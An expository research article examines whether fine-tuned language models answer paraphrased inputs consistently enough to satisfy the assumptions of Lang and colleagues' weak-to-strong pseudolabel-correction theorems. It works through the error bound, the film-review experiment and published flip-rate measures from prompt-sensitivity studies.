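# Do fine-tuned language models answer consistently enough for weak-to-strong correction guarantees?

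## What do the correction guarantees assume about the student?

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable language model, the student, on labels produced by a less capable model, the teacher. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels. Nobody has checked them, and they may be wrong. The teacher can be a simple keyword rule instead of a neural network, such as one that labels a film review positive whenever it contains the word "incredible".

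One reason to train models this way is that correct labels are expensive, while a small model or a crude rule can produce unchecked labels in bulk. The other reason is AI safety. If AI systems come to exceed human ability, people will have to supervise work they cannot fully check, and researchers can study a version of that problem today by having a small model supervise a large one.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could have done. They tried this on language classification tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. In nearly every case the student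 was more accurate than its teacher, though usually much less accurate than the large model trained on correct labels.

This is odd, because training rewards the student only for agreeing with the teacher. A large network has the capacity to reproduce every pseudolabel, mistakes included, and would get a perfect training score by doing so. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some errors. They also began to overfit to those errors within a single pass through the data. Yet larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller ones did, although extra capacity should make copying easier.

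Pseudolabel correction occurs when the student makes fewer errors than the teacher on the inputs that the teacher labelled. The term goes back at least to *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022), which paired it with "coverage expansion", meaning good performance on inputs that the teacher left unlabelled. Coverage expansion has its own theorem, which relies on much the same assumption about the student.

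The teacher is a fixed function, so it gives the same input the same label every time, and its mistakes follow a pattern that a student could learn. The usual explanation of how models learn from bad labels does not apply, because it relies on random mistakes that scatter among similar inputs and average out. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from this difficulty. On its account, correction happens when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without getting other pseudolabels wrong as well.

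Lang and colleagues' correction guarantee needs an assumption about the student as well as one about the data, because some students can copy their teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels reviews by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and a student sees only word counts. The student can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the teacher exactly, correcting none of its errors. A student that works from a pretrained representation of the whole review has a harder time isolating two words. Lang and colleagues use such a student in the film-review experiment that accompanies their theory.

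### Neighbourhoods, flips and expansion

The assumption about the student concerns its answers to close variants of the same input. Lang and colleagues give every input x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that count as its close variants. They require only that the relation be symmetric, so if one input is a neighbour of another, the second must also be a neighbour of the first. For text, their leading example is the set of fluent paraphrases of x, and another is the set of inputs within some distance of x in a model's internal representation. The theorems hold for any choice of neighbourhood, but wider neighbourhoods link more of the data together and give the student more chances to answer inconsistently.

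A flip occurs when the student's label changes as a variant that should keep its label replaces the original input. For a student f, the chance of a flip at x is

r(f, x) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x) ),

the probability that x and a random neighbour x′ get different labels. The random neighbour comes from the data distribution, restricted to the neighbourhood. A paraphrase that people often write therefore counts for more than a contorted one that hardly anyone would, even if the contorted one is the easier way to trip the model up.

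The strict version of the consistency condition requires r(f, x) = 0 at most inputs. At those inputs no neighbour may flip, so one bad paraphrase among ten thousand disqualifies the input. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, since it must hold against an opponent who searches for the worst variant. In the average-case version, the student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η, where η is a chosen tolerance. With η = 0.1, an input that has a hundred equally likely paraphrases passes if at most ten of them flip. The theorems allow some inputs to fail, but this non-robust share reduces how much correction they can guarantee.

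Averaging r(f, x) over all inputs gives the average flip rate, the probability that a random input and a random neighbour of it get different labels. If the average flip rate is low, the non-robust share is also low, because r(f, x) can't be large for many inputs when its average is small. So a student can satisfy the average-case condition by giving most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours.

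Consistency in this sense does not measure accuracy. A student that answers "positive" to every input never flips, and is ruled out only because it fits the pseudolabels badly. An accurate student can also fail if the neighbourhoods are poorly constructed. If a paraphrase drops the word "not" and reverses the meaning of a review, labelling both versions correctly counts as a flip.

The assumption about the data is expansion. Consider all the inputs of one true class that the teacher has labelled, and divide them into those with correct pseudolabels (the good inputs) and those with wrong ones (the bad inputs). The teacher must be right more than half the time within the class. Now pick a set U of good inputs and collect all its neighbours. Expansion with factor c requires that

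P( N(U) | bad ) > c · P( U | good )

whenever U makes up more than some minimum fraction q of the good inputs. With c at 0.5, for example, any set containing 60 per cent of the good inputs must have neighbours among more than 30 per cent of the bad ones. Lang and colleagues do not impose this on every conceivable set. It has to hold only for sets that a student of the given type could generate, namely the good inputs that such a student labels correctly and robustly. That restriction makes the property possible to estimate from a finite sample.

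### The argument on a hundred reviews

Suppose the teacher labels 100 negative film reviews, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly as positive. The reviews fall into 20 groups of five, each with one mislabelled review and four correctly labelled paraphrases of it. Suppose also that the student never flips, so it gives all five reviews in a group the same label.

Such a student cannot copy the teacher, because the teacher used two different labels within each group and the student can give only one. In each group, the student disagrees with the teacher once if it answers "negative", on the mislabelled review, and four times if it answers "positive". Training reduces disagreements, so the best-fitting student answers "negative" in all 20 groups and ends up with 20 disagreements and no errors.

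A student that fits the pseudolabels less well still improves on the teacher. If it answers "positive" in two of the groups, it disagrees with the teacher on 26 reviews and makes 10 true errors, half the teacher's number. Each group it gets wrong adds three disagreements and five errors, so someone with only the pseudolabels could work out the student's true error from the disagreement count. The theorems generalise this conversion by using disagreement measured during training to bound the true error, which can't be measured without correct labels.

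The guarantees depend as much on the links between reviews as on the student. If the 20 mislabelled reviews and their paraphrases were all sarcastic, and none had a correctly labelled neighbour, a perfectly consistent student could still reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. Expansion rules this out. It holds in the groups of five, where any set of good reviews has neighbours among at least as large a fraction of the bad ones, so c is 1.

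If the student is allowed to flip, meaning to label neighbouring reviews differently, dense neighbourhoods can hide copying. In small groups, copying is easy to spot because the student has to give each mislabelled review a different label from all four of its neighbours. Suppose we add links until every good review neighbours the other 79 good ones and every bad review neighbours the other 19 bad ones, keeping the four links from each bad review to good ones. This removes no links, and c is still 1. A student that copies the teacher outright now flips on only one of each good review's 80 neighbours (1.25 per cent) and four of each bad review's 23 (about 17 per cent), so its average flip rate over all 100 reviews is roughly 4.5 per cent. With the tolerance set at 0.2, this student counts as robust at every review even though it has corrected none of the teacher's mistakes.

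So once some flips are allowed, ordinary expansion is no longer enough, and Lang and colleagues replace it with robust expansion. They build a graph that links neighbouring inputs and weight each link by the probabilities of the two inputs it joins. Robust expansion holds if a set of good inputs still reaches enough of the bad ones after the worst possible deletion of links, up to a fraction η of the set's total link weight. The fraction of bad inputs it reaches must be at least c times the fraction of good inputs in the set. A set fails if its neighbourhood is large only because of a few light links.

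The dense version of the example fails in this way. The links from good reviews to bad ones together carry 1.25 per cent of the weight attached to the good reviews, so an opponent with a tolerance of 1.25 per cent can cut all of them, and c drops to zero. With a tolerance of half a per cent, the opponent can cut two fifths of them, and c falls from 1 to 0.6. A theorem can still use that value, but at half a per cent the copying student no longer counts as robust at any of the 100 reviews. With a larger tolerance, a theorem can cover less consistent students, but the data must contain more links between good and bad reviews.

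The general proof follows the same route. It starts with the good inputs where the student is both correct and robust. This set must be large if the student fits most of the pseudolabels and is robust at most inputs. Robust expansion gives the set many neighbours among the bad inputs, even after removing every link across which the student's label changes, because those links make up at most η of the weight at each robust input. Across each remaining link, the student gives the bad input the same label as its good neighbour, and that label is correct because both inputs belong to the same class. The student therefore corrects the teacher's labels on all of these bad inputs.

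Each correction is a disagreement with the teacher, so corrections account for part of the student's total disagreement, and only the rest can be mistakes on inputs that the teacher got right. The resulting error bound depends on the teacher's error rate, c and the non-robust share.

### Where the assumption comes from

The idea is older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) tried to identify university course pages on the web from a handful of labelled examples. They used two views of each page, the words on it and the words in the hyperlinks pointing to it, and assumed that either view alone could determine the correct label. In their method, co-training, a classifier that uses one view labels pages for a classifier that uses the other. They represented the data as a graph, with the first view's possible values on one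 side, the second view's on the other, and an edge between any two values that can occur together on a page. Since the two views must agree on every page's label, all the values in a connected part of the graph must share a label.

That is a very strict requirement, but it applies to the true labels, and the student satisfied its own requirement automatically. Lang and colleagues show this by defining a page's neighbours as all the pages with the same second view. A classifier that looks only at the second view must give all these neighbours the same answer. The strong assumption in Blum and Mitchell was that the two views are statistically independent once the label is fixed, which they conceded was "perhaps not really so plausible after all". They showed that their method could still work with some disagreement between the views, provided that independence held.

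Six years later, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced the independence assumption with expansion. Expansion means that, whatever set of pages the two classifiers are confident about, there are enough further pages on which exactly one of them is confident, so that it can pass labels to the other. In exchange, they had to assume that the classifiers were never "confident but wrong", and the two views still had to agree on every example. They also estimated, with a rough calculation rather than a theorem, that if a small share of examples breaks the agreement between views, errors build up slowly at first and then fast once the classifiers have covered most of the data.

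*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) extends the expansion assumption to neural networks that learn from an earlier model's pseudolabels. The inputs aren't split into separate views, and two inputs are neighbours if small perturbations or standard data alterations can turn them into the same input. Because the network sees the whole input, it can label neighbours differently. Consistency is therefore not automatic, and inconsistency is defined as the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration changes the student's label. The analysis also assumes that the true classes are separated, meaning that few inputs have a neighbour with a different true label.

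In Wei and colleagues' proof, a consistent student that repeats the teacher's mistake on a bad input must make the same mistake on that input's good neighbours, where it then disagrees with the teacher. If the bad inputs have enough good neighbours, repeating the teacher's mistakes produces more disagreement than correcting them. Wei and colleagues do not require the student to be perfectly consistent, and they add the inconsistency measure to the training objective as a penalty. But their measure counts an input as inconsistent if even one variant changes the label, however rare that variant is.

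Adversarial robustness is a demanding requirement for text, because a paragraph has an enormous number of fluent paraphrases and it would be surprising if a model gave all of them the same label. Lang and colleagues had a more direct reason to relax it. Ordinary fine-tuned students correct their teachers without any training against adversarial variants, and earlier experiments had found that such training adds little. A guarantee that covered only adversarially robust students would have left most of the observed cases unexplained. The average-case version allows every input to have an adversarial variant, as long as such variants are a small part of the neighbourhood. In return, it requires the data to meet a stronger condition, robust expansion, which they borrowed from work on random walks and graph partitioning.

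More recent work has mostly kept the condition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) restates the definitions and attributes expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern simple enough for the teacher to use and one that only the student can use. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains models to grade steps of biological reasoning, assumes that a grader's scores vary little between similar steps. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls stable output under small input changes a "crucial prerequisite" for a student to surpass its teacher.

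The theorems prove that consistency and expansion together limit the error of a student that fits the pseudolabels well enough. They do not prove that an inconsistent student must fail, so "prerequisite" is too strong a word for consistency. A student that flips its answers too often is not covered by these neighbourhood theorems, but it may still correct its teacher for some other reason. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) instead analyses the same kind of training through latent concepts, which are hidden variables that a pretrained model is assumed to have learned, and finds that fine-tuning directly on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the true labelling.

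## How much inconsistency can the guarantee tolerate?

### The bound, term by term

Lang and colleagues state the average-case guarantee as Theorem B.1 of their paper. It deals with one true class at a time, and only with the inputs that the teacher labelled, because a teacher may abstain on the rest. Four quantities go into it:

- α, the teacher's error rate on that class
- e, the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher
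- p, the non-robust share at the chosen tolerance η
- c, the robust expansion factor at the same η

The student's true error is then at most

[e − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αp] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

Expansion compares sets of bad inputs with sets of good ones. The adjusted factor c′ expresses the same comparison for the class as a whole. It equals c when c is 0 or 1 and is slightly larger in between.

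The formula follows from the proof's split of disagreements into corrections and new mistakes. Let k be the share of inputs on which the student corrects the teacher. With only two labels, the student's true errors are its e − k new mistakes plus the α − k teacher errors that it has kept. It follows that

e = (true error) − α + 2k.

Since e and α are fixed, a lower limit on k gives an upper limit on the true error. The student is both correct and robust on at least 1 − (true error) − p of the inputs, so by robust expansion, k is at least c′α times that share. Substituting this bound into the equation and solving for the true error gives the theorem.

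The non-robust share, p, raises the bound because an input where the student changes its answer too often cannot be relied on to pass its correct label to mislabelled neighbours. When c is 1, each percentage point of p raises the bound by 0.25 points if the teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and by 1.5 points if it is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Two extreme cases help check the formula. With no expansion (c = 0), the bound is e + α, which holds for any student and can never show an improvement on the teacher. With c = 1 and p = 0, it becomes (e − α)/(1 − 2α), as in Blum and Mitchell's setting. In the hundred-review example, the teacher was wrong on 20 reviews and one student disagreed with it on 26, so this second formula gives 0.06/0.6, or 10 per cent, which matches the ten errors counted there.

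The theorem also requires that the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust be at most 1 − q − α, where q is the minimum set size in the expansion condition. This share can't exceed e + p, so any student with e + p ≤ 1 − q − α meets this requirement.

A bound that exceeds the teacher's own error is no guarantee of correction. Setting the bound below α and solving for p gives the largest non-robust share at which the theorem still promises some:

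p < 1 − α − e/(2c′α).

If a student corrects every teacher error and adds none, e equals α. Even with c at 1, the theorem can then guarantee correction only if p, the non-robust share, is below ½ − α. For a teacher that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, p must be below 20 per cent.

### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Their teacher is the "incredible" and "horrible" rule, which labels each review according to whichever word occurs more often. It abstains on a tie, including when neither word appears, so it labels only 6 per cent of the reviews. Of the reviews it labels, about twice as many are truly negative as truly positive.

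The student is a linear classifier that works on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to represent a text. Training adjusts only the classifier, so the student is much simpler than the fully fine-tuned models in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Lang and colleagues trained it five times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the labelled training reviews. They used the teacher's labels on the remaining 20 per cent to decide when to stop, so no true labels influenced training.

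To measure expansion, they used paraphrase models to link reviews that the teacher got wrong to reviews that it got right. In one example, the teacher gives a positive label to a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". One model removes the keyword "incredible", leaving "a burden". GPT-4 then adds the correct keyword to make "a horrible burden", and the teacher now labels the review negative. They used a classifier trained on true labels to remove paraphrases that had changed sentiment, but that classifier is wrong on 10.6 per cent of reviews.

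They then took the good reviews that a trained student labelled correctly and measured what share of the mislabelled reviews had a constructed neighbour in that set. They divided this share by the set's share of all good reviews to estimate c, and kept the lowest estimate from the five students. This estimate may be too low, because mislabelled reviews may have suitable neighbours that the paraphrase models did not produce. It could also be too high if none of the five students is the one whose set expands least.

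| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher (e), worst of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Published value of the bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the published bound is below the teacher's error, and the student corrected the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the worst of the five students was less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it does not. That conclusion is fair, but it rests on two classes of one dataset.

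The published bounds also leave out p. According to Appendix E of the paper, the calculation ignores the non-robust share because the aim was to show that expansion exists. This in effect sets p to zero, as if the student were robust on every review. Lang and colleagues also report no flip rate for any of their students, so the experiment tests only the assumption about the data, not the one about the student.

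The good match between bounds and errors doesn't fill this gap, because a positive p would only raise the bounds, and the observed errors would still lie below them. The match is also less exact than it looks, because another table in the paper implies an average error of 4.5 per cent on the labelled negative reviews (95.5 per cent accuracy), slightly higher than the 4 per cent listed as the worst of five runs.

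In the final version, published at NeurIPS in 2024, Lang and colleagues give the same bounds and the same explanation in Appendix E. They add a proposition that the strict version's expansion condition fails if the student can reproduce the teacher's labels exactly. A student that copies the teacher flips at every good review that has a mislabelled neighbour, so none of those reviews is robust. The remaining good reviews have no mislabelled neighbours, so c is zero. The measured value of c is therefore specific to the kind of student used, a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, which is fairly inflexible. A more flexible student, such as a large model with all its weights open to training, might fit the teacher's labels more closely, which lowers e, but it might also have a lower c.

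### The missing number

With the published figures for negative reviews, c′ is 0.862 and the bound is about

0.05 + 0.23p.

The teacher's error is 0.11, so the theorem guarantees correction only while p is below about 0.26. This means the student can be non-robust at up to roughly a quarter of the labelled negative reviews before the theorem stops guaranteeing any improvement over counting two words. The precondition is looser, since at p = 0.26 it holds as long as q is below about 0.51, but Lang and colleagues do not give the q for their measurement.

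The allowance is sensitive to rounding in the published figures. The teacher's error on negative reviews is 10.5 per cent in the paper's accuracy table, and using that value instead of 11 per cent lowers the allowance from 0.26 to 0.23.

The amount of inconsistency the guarantee can tolerate also depends on which version of the theorem one uses. The simpler bound in the paper's main text is about 0.09 + 0.28p for negative reviews, and it guarantees correction only while p is below about 0.07. The larger allowance of 0.26 comes from the tighter bound in the appendix, which was also used to calculate the published values.

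For positive reviews the bound is about 0.37 + 0.65p, which is above the teacher's error of 0.33 even with perfect consistency (p = 0). With this teacher and this much expansion, the student would have to disagree with the teacher on fewer than about 26 per cent of the reviews for the bound to fall below the teacher's error. In the worst run it disagreed on 29 per cent.

The companion theorem on coverage expansion, which concerns the 94 per cent of reviews that the teacher left unlabelled, can be even stricter. It applies only if e + p is less than c(1 − q − α), where p is now the non-robust share among unlabelled reviews and c measures how well the student's mistakes there expand into correctly labelled reviews. For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured c at only 0.16. Even if q is zero, the right-hand side is then about 0.14, and e is already 0.12. The theorem therefore applies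 only if the student is non-robust on no more than about 2 per cent of the unlabelled negative reviews. For positive reviews, where c is 0.75, the same condition allows about 21 per cent.

### From non-robust inputs to flip rates

Experimenters rarely report the non-robust share, p, because estimating it takes many variants of each input. An average flip rate is much easier to obtain, and Lang and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that p is at most this rate divided by η. For example, if more than 26 per cent of reviews flipped on more than a tenth of their neighbours, the average flip rate would have to exceed 2.6 per cent. A student with an average flip rate below 2.6 per cent therefore meets the allowance at η = 0.1. The average has to come from the inputs that the theorem covers, here the negative reviews that the teacher labelled.

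The second column below does this conversion for several tolerances, with c held at its measured value of 0.848.

| Tolerance η | Average flip rate that keeps p below 0.26 | Highest possible c if all neighbourhoods have equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.8% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0 |

These rates are safe limits, but a student that exceeds one of them may still pass. If its flips are concentrated on a few difficult reviews, the average can be high while p stays low. At η = 0.1, a student with an average flip rate between 2.6 and 33 per cent could pass or fail, depending on how its flips are distributed. Above 33 per cent it must fail, even if its flips are distributed as favourably as possible, covering every neighbour of the reviews where it is not robust and a tenth of the neighbours of all other reviews.

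The permitted flip rate in the table grows with η, but c has to be the robust expansion factor at the same η, and that factor falls as η grows, so a large η is not necessarily the best choice. Lang and colleagues measured c only for η = 0, where every link counts. Their method accepts any neighbour with a nonzero chance of occurring. A paraphrase that GPT-4 was asked to write with a particular keyword may well be a rare neighbour, and rare neighbours have light links, which use up the least tolerance when cut.

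Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every review's neighbourhood has the same total probability. Mislabelled reviews make up 11 per cent of the reviews labelled negative, and good ones make up the other 89 per cent. Even if every link from a mislabelled review led to a good one, those links would carry at most 11/89, or about 12 per cent, of the weight attached to the good reviews. An opponent who may cut more than that can separate the two groups completely, which makes c zero. The theorem requires the full set of good reviews to expand, because a linear classifier that answers "negative" to everything is correct and robust on all of them. The last column of the table gives the highest value of c that this argument allows.

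The theorem guarantees correction for negative reviews only if c is above about 0.58. Under the equal-weight assumption, this requires η to be below about 0.05. The best compromise is near η = 0.03, where p must stay below about 0.19 and the average flip rate can be at most about 0.6 per cent. Links to reviews with neither keyword would lower this limit further, because they add weight to the good reviews without connecting them to mislabelled ones.

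Real neighbourhoods may differ in weight. If mislabelled reviews have much larger neighbourhoods than good ones, more of the links run between the two groups and the higher rates in the table become possible again. Nobody has measured robust expansion on these reviews at any positive η, so the allowance for this experiment is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Even the 2.6 per cent figure at η = 0.1 depends on a favourable assumption about the data, and the 5 and 13 per cent figures depend on stronger ones.

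Changing the neighbourhoods involves a similar compromise. Suppose neighbouring reviews could differ only in punctuation. The student would almost never flip, but the teacher would not change its label either, because punctuation does not affect which keyword a review contains. No mislabelled review would have a good neighbour, and c would be zero. The theorem can give a guarantee for this teacher only if the neighbourhoods are wide enough to allow replacing "incredible" with "horrible", which took two rounds of rewriting in the experiment. Widening them further improves ordinary expansion but causes more flips, and some of the added rewrites may change the true sentiment. A low flip rate on small edits is therefore weak evidence that the consistency condition holds, unless those edits also change the teacher's label.

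### If the condition fails

A student that exceeds the allowance may still correct its teacher, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the positive reviews, the theorem gave no guarantee even for a perfectly consistent student, yet the five students averaged 69.1 per cent accuracy on the reviews that the teacher had labelled, against the teacher's 67.1 per cent. The runs varied too much for this to count as a clear gain, but it is not a sign of failure either. A high flip rate would undermine one explanation of why students outperform their teachers, but not the observation that they often do.

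Several other theories derive such gains without using neighbourhoods. Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, which is how far it remains from the teacher's labels after training. In that theory, disagreement with the teacher measures the gain, whereas in Theorem B.1 it raises the error bound. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too weak. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) studies Gaussian data and finds that a student can succeed even when its teacher's labels are close to random guesses. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a small nonlinear network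 trained on labels from a linear one, and attributes the gain to the features that the student learns. None of these results requires the student to answer paraphrases consistently, but they concern models far simpler than a fine-tuned language model and don't establish that a language model corrects its teacher's errors in any of these ways.

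## Which changes to a prompt count, and what do the published measures show?

Lang and colleagues published no flip rates for their students, so estimates must come from studies that altered prompts for other reasons, usually to test how reliable a benchmark score is. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists paraphrasing, letter case, separators, spacing and the order of answer options among the changes researchers have tried. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues also insert typos, personas, emotional phrases and stray quotation marks. Only some of these changes are relevant to the correction theorem.

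### Which variants belong to a neighbourhood

The neighbours in r(f, x) come from the data distribution, so a variant that cannot occur there adds nothing to r(f, x), even if it reliably flips the answer. A variant counts if the training run could have produced it, so a paraphrase missing from the training set counts if a reviewer might have written it.

A language model usually reads the review inside a template, which is a fixed instruction and layout used for each input. For example, the template might be a question about whether the review is positive, followed by the review's text. If every input in the run has the same template, a prompt with a different template has probability zero in that run.

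| Change | Counts if | Does not count if |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the input text | the people who supply the data might write it that way | only a tester would write it |
| Rewording the instruction | the run draws on several instructions | the run uses one instruction throughout |
| Changing the layout | the texts themselves vary in layout, or the run varies its template | the layout belongs to a fixed template |
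| Reordering the options | the run randomises their order | the order never changes |
| Adding an irrelevant cue | such cues occur in the data | only a tester adds them |

The same edit can be a change to the input text or to the instruction, depending on how the model is used. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reworded questions about chest X-rays, for instance by replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". If doctors type their own questions, this is a change to the input text. If every image is paired with the same standard question, it is a change to the instruction, which the theorem does not account for.

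Many prompt studies alter only the template. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) reworded the task description but not the text to classify, so none of its variants would count in a run with a fixed template. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) edited templates and prompt bodies separately. In most of the small prompted models it tested, the choice of template explained more of the variation in output scores than the choice of question did. A study that mixes the two kinds of edit may therefore mostly measure the effect of template changes, which the theorem leaves out.

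The theorem could cover new instructions if a run picked each input's template at random from a pool. This would do little for correction if the teacher labels the review without a template, because every templated version of that review would then have the same pseudolabel, and links between those versions would never connect a mislabelled input to a correctly labelled one.

Reordered options can be more useful. If the teacher picks the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other, the two versions form the kind of link that correction needs. But swapping options A and B also changes the correct letter, so if the labels are letters, the two versions have different true labels. The label has to depend on the answers' content, for example by recording whether the alphabetically earlier answer is the better one. This relabelling changes neither the error rate nor the student's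 disagreement with the teacher.

Adding an irrelevant cue, such as the remark "I think the answer is B", counts only if the run's own prompts contain similar cues. The word "incredible" is a poor guide to a film's quality, but it occurs in real reviews, so variants with and without it count. Adding a cue also changes the wording, and some answers would have flipped with any rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares cues with a baseline of harmless rewordings. An uncertain or colourful style caused clearly more change than the baseline, while altering gender mostly did not.

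### Neighbours with a different true label

Faulty paraphrases, which change the true label, make an accurate student look inconsistent. They also can't help with correction, because the proof uses only neighbours of the same class. Even a low fault rate matters, since the permitted flip rates are small. Suppose there are two labels, a student flips on 2 per cent of sound paraphrases, and 5 per cent of the test paraphrases have changed the true label. If the student gives 98 per cent of those faulty paraphrases a new label, its measured average flip rate is

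0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%,

more than three times the real figure. With five paraphrases per input, about 23 per cent of inputs would have at least one faulty paraphrase if the faults fell at random. For comparison, the film-review limit at η = 0.1 was 2.6 per cent.

Yes-or-no questions are especially easy to spoil, because rewording them can reverse the correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that a model that answers "yes" when asked if a finding is present should answer "no" when asked if doctors can rule it out. Other changes in meaning are harder to see. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) gives an example about whether it is acceptable to cancel a job interview. Being too lazy to get out of bed weakens the case for cancelling, and so does lacking the motivation to leave a comfortable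 bed. Feeling too sick to get up sounds similar but strengthens the case.

Srikanth and colleagues accept a paraphrase if it keeps the correct label, fits the rest of the problem and describes the same situation, even if it does not mean exactly the same thing as the original. Romanou and colleagues likewise accept a change if it preserves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. These standards suit the theorem, which needs neighbours to have the same label but doesn't need them to mean the same thing.

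Human review is the most direct check on paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues had people write 7,782 paraphrases and validated all of them by hand, but most studies review only a sample. For *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) gave 100 pairs to two annotators, who judged 99 per cent of them equivalent. One fault in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true fault rate of about 5 per cent, so faulty paraphrases could account for a flip rate of 2 per cent but not for one of 20 per cent. Not every fault produces a spurious flip, however, because a paraphrase can change the meaning without changing the label.

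Checking for two-way entailment takes less work. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, so two sentences that entail each other should be equivalent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a separate classifier to test both directions, while Arakelyan and colleagues used the model under test. The second method ensures that the model itself classifies the two sentences as equivalent, so a flip is harder to attribute to a difference in meaning. But it also discards valid paraphrases that the model wrongly rejects, and those may be the most likely to cause flips. Each model also gets its own set of paraphrases, which makes models harder to compare.

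A judge model is a language model used to decide whether two texts are equivalent. The judge in Sadanandan and Behzadan kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray, and a second judge from another company agreed on 458 of 500 pairs. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write paraphrases and to judge them, and Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o for both tasks. A model that misses a change in meaning when writing a paraphrase may miss it again when judging, so the human checks in those last two studies are important.

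Faulty paraphrases inflate flip rates by varying amounts. In one fine-tuned medical model, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) traced only 10 of 114 flips to rewrites that reversed the question or altered a phrase such as "rule out". The problem may be larger for paraphrases that involve negation. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a flip rate of 39 per cent for these, against 7 to 10 per cent for other kinds. However, their judge rejected 93 per cent of the negation paraphrases as not equivalent, so some of those flips may have been correct answers to a changed question.

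### From published measures to r(f, x)

The average flip rate is the measure closest to the theorem. Experimenters test several variants of each input, record the share that flip the model's answer, and average over inputs. If the variants are representative of the neighbourhood, this average estimates the mean of r(f, x), and that mean limits the non-robust share p.

Many studies instead report an any-of-k flip rate, the share of inputs for which at least one of k tested variants causes a flip. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives both measures and illustrates the difference with a question that has four paraphrases, one of which flips. That question contributes 100 per cent to the any-of-4 rate and 25 per cent to the average. In general, an input with any flip at all has between one and k of them, so

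(any-of-k rate)/k ≤ average flip rate ≤ any-of-k rate.

An any-of-5 rate of 20 per cent could thus mean an average anywhere from 4 to 20 per cent. The average is within the film-review limit of 2.6 per cent if the any-of-5 rate is below 2.6 per cent, and exceeds the limit if the any-of-5 rate is above 13 per cent. Between those two rates, the average could be on either side of the limit.

Any-of-k rates also rise with k, so figures from studies with different numbers of variants are not comparable. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the medical model MedGemma-4B and found that at least one paraphrase flipped the answer on 12.4 per cent of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2 per cent of questions with five, while only 4.8 per cent of individual paraphrases flipped it. If flips occurred at random at that rate, the figures would be 13.7 and 21.8 per cent, so the observed flips were only slightly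 concentrated on particular questions. As k grows, the any-of-k rate approaches the share of inputs with at least one neighbour that flips the answer, which is the quantity in the strict version of the consistency condition.

A handful of variants is also too few to measure p directly. With five variants, the smallest nonzero share of flips is 20 per cent, so an experimenter can't tell an input with r(f, x) = 0.05 from one with r(f, x) = 0.15. For an input exactly at a tolerance of 0.1, at least one of the five variants flips the answer about 41 per cent of the time.

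Faghih and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across all wordings. With two labels, these answers differ when more than about half of the variants flip the original answer. The mismatch rate therefore approximates p at η = 0.5, a tolerance too high to be useful in the film-review example.

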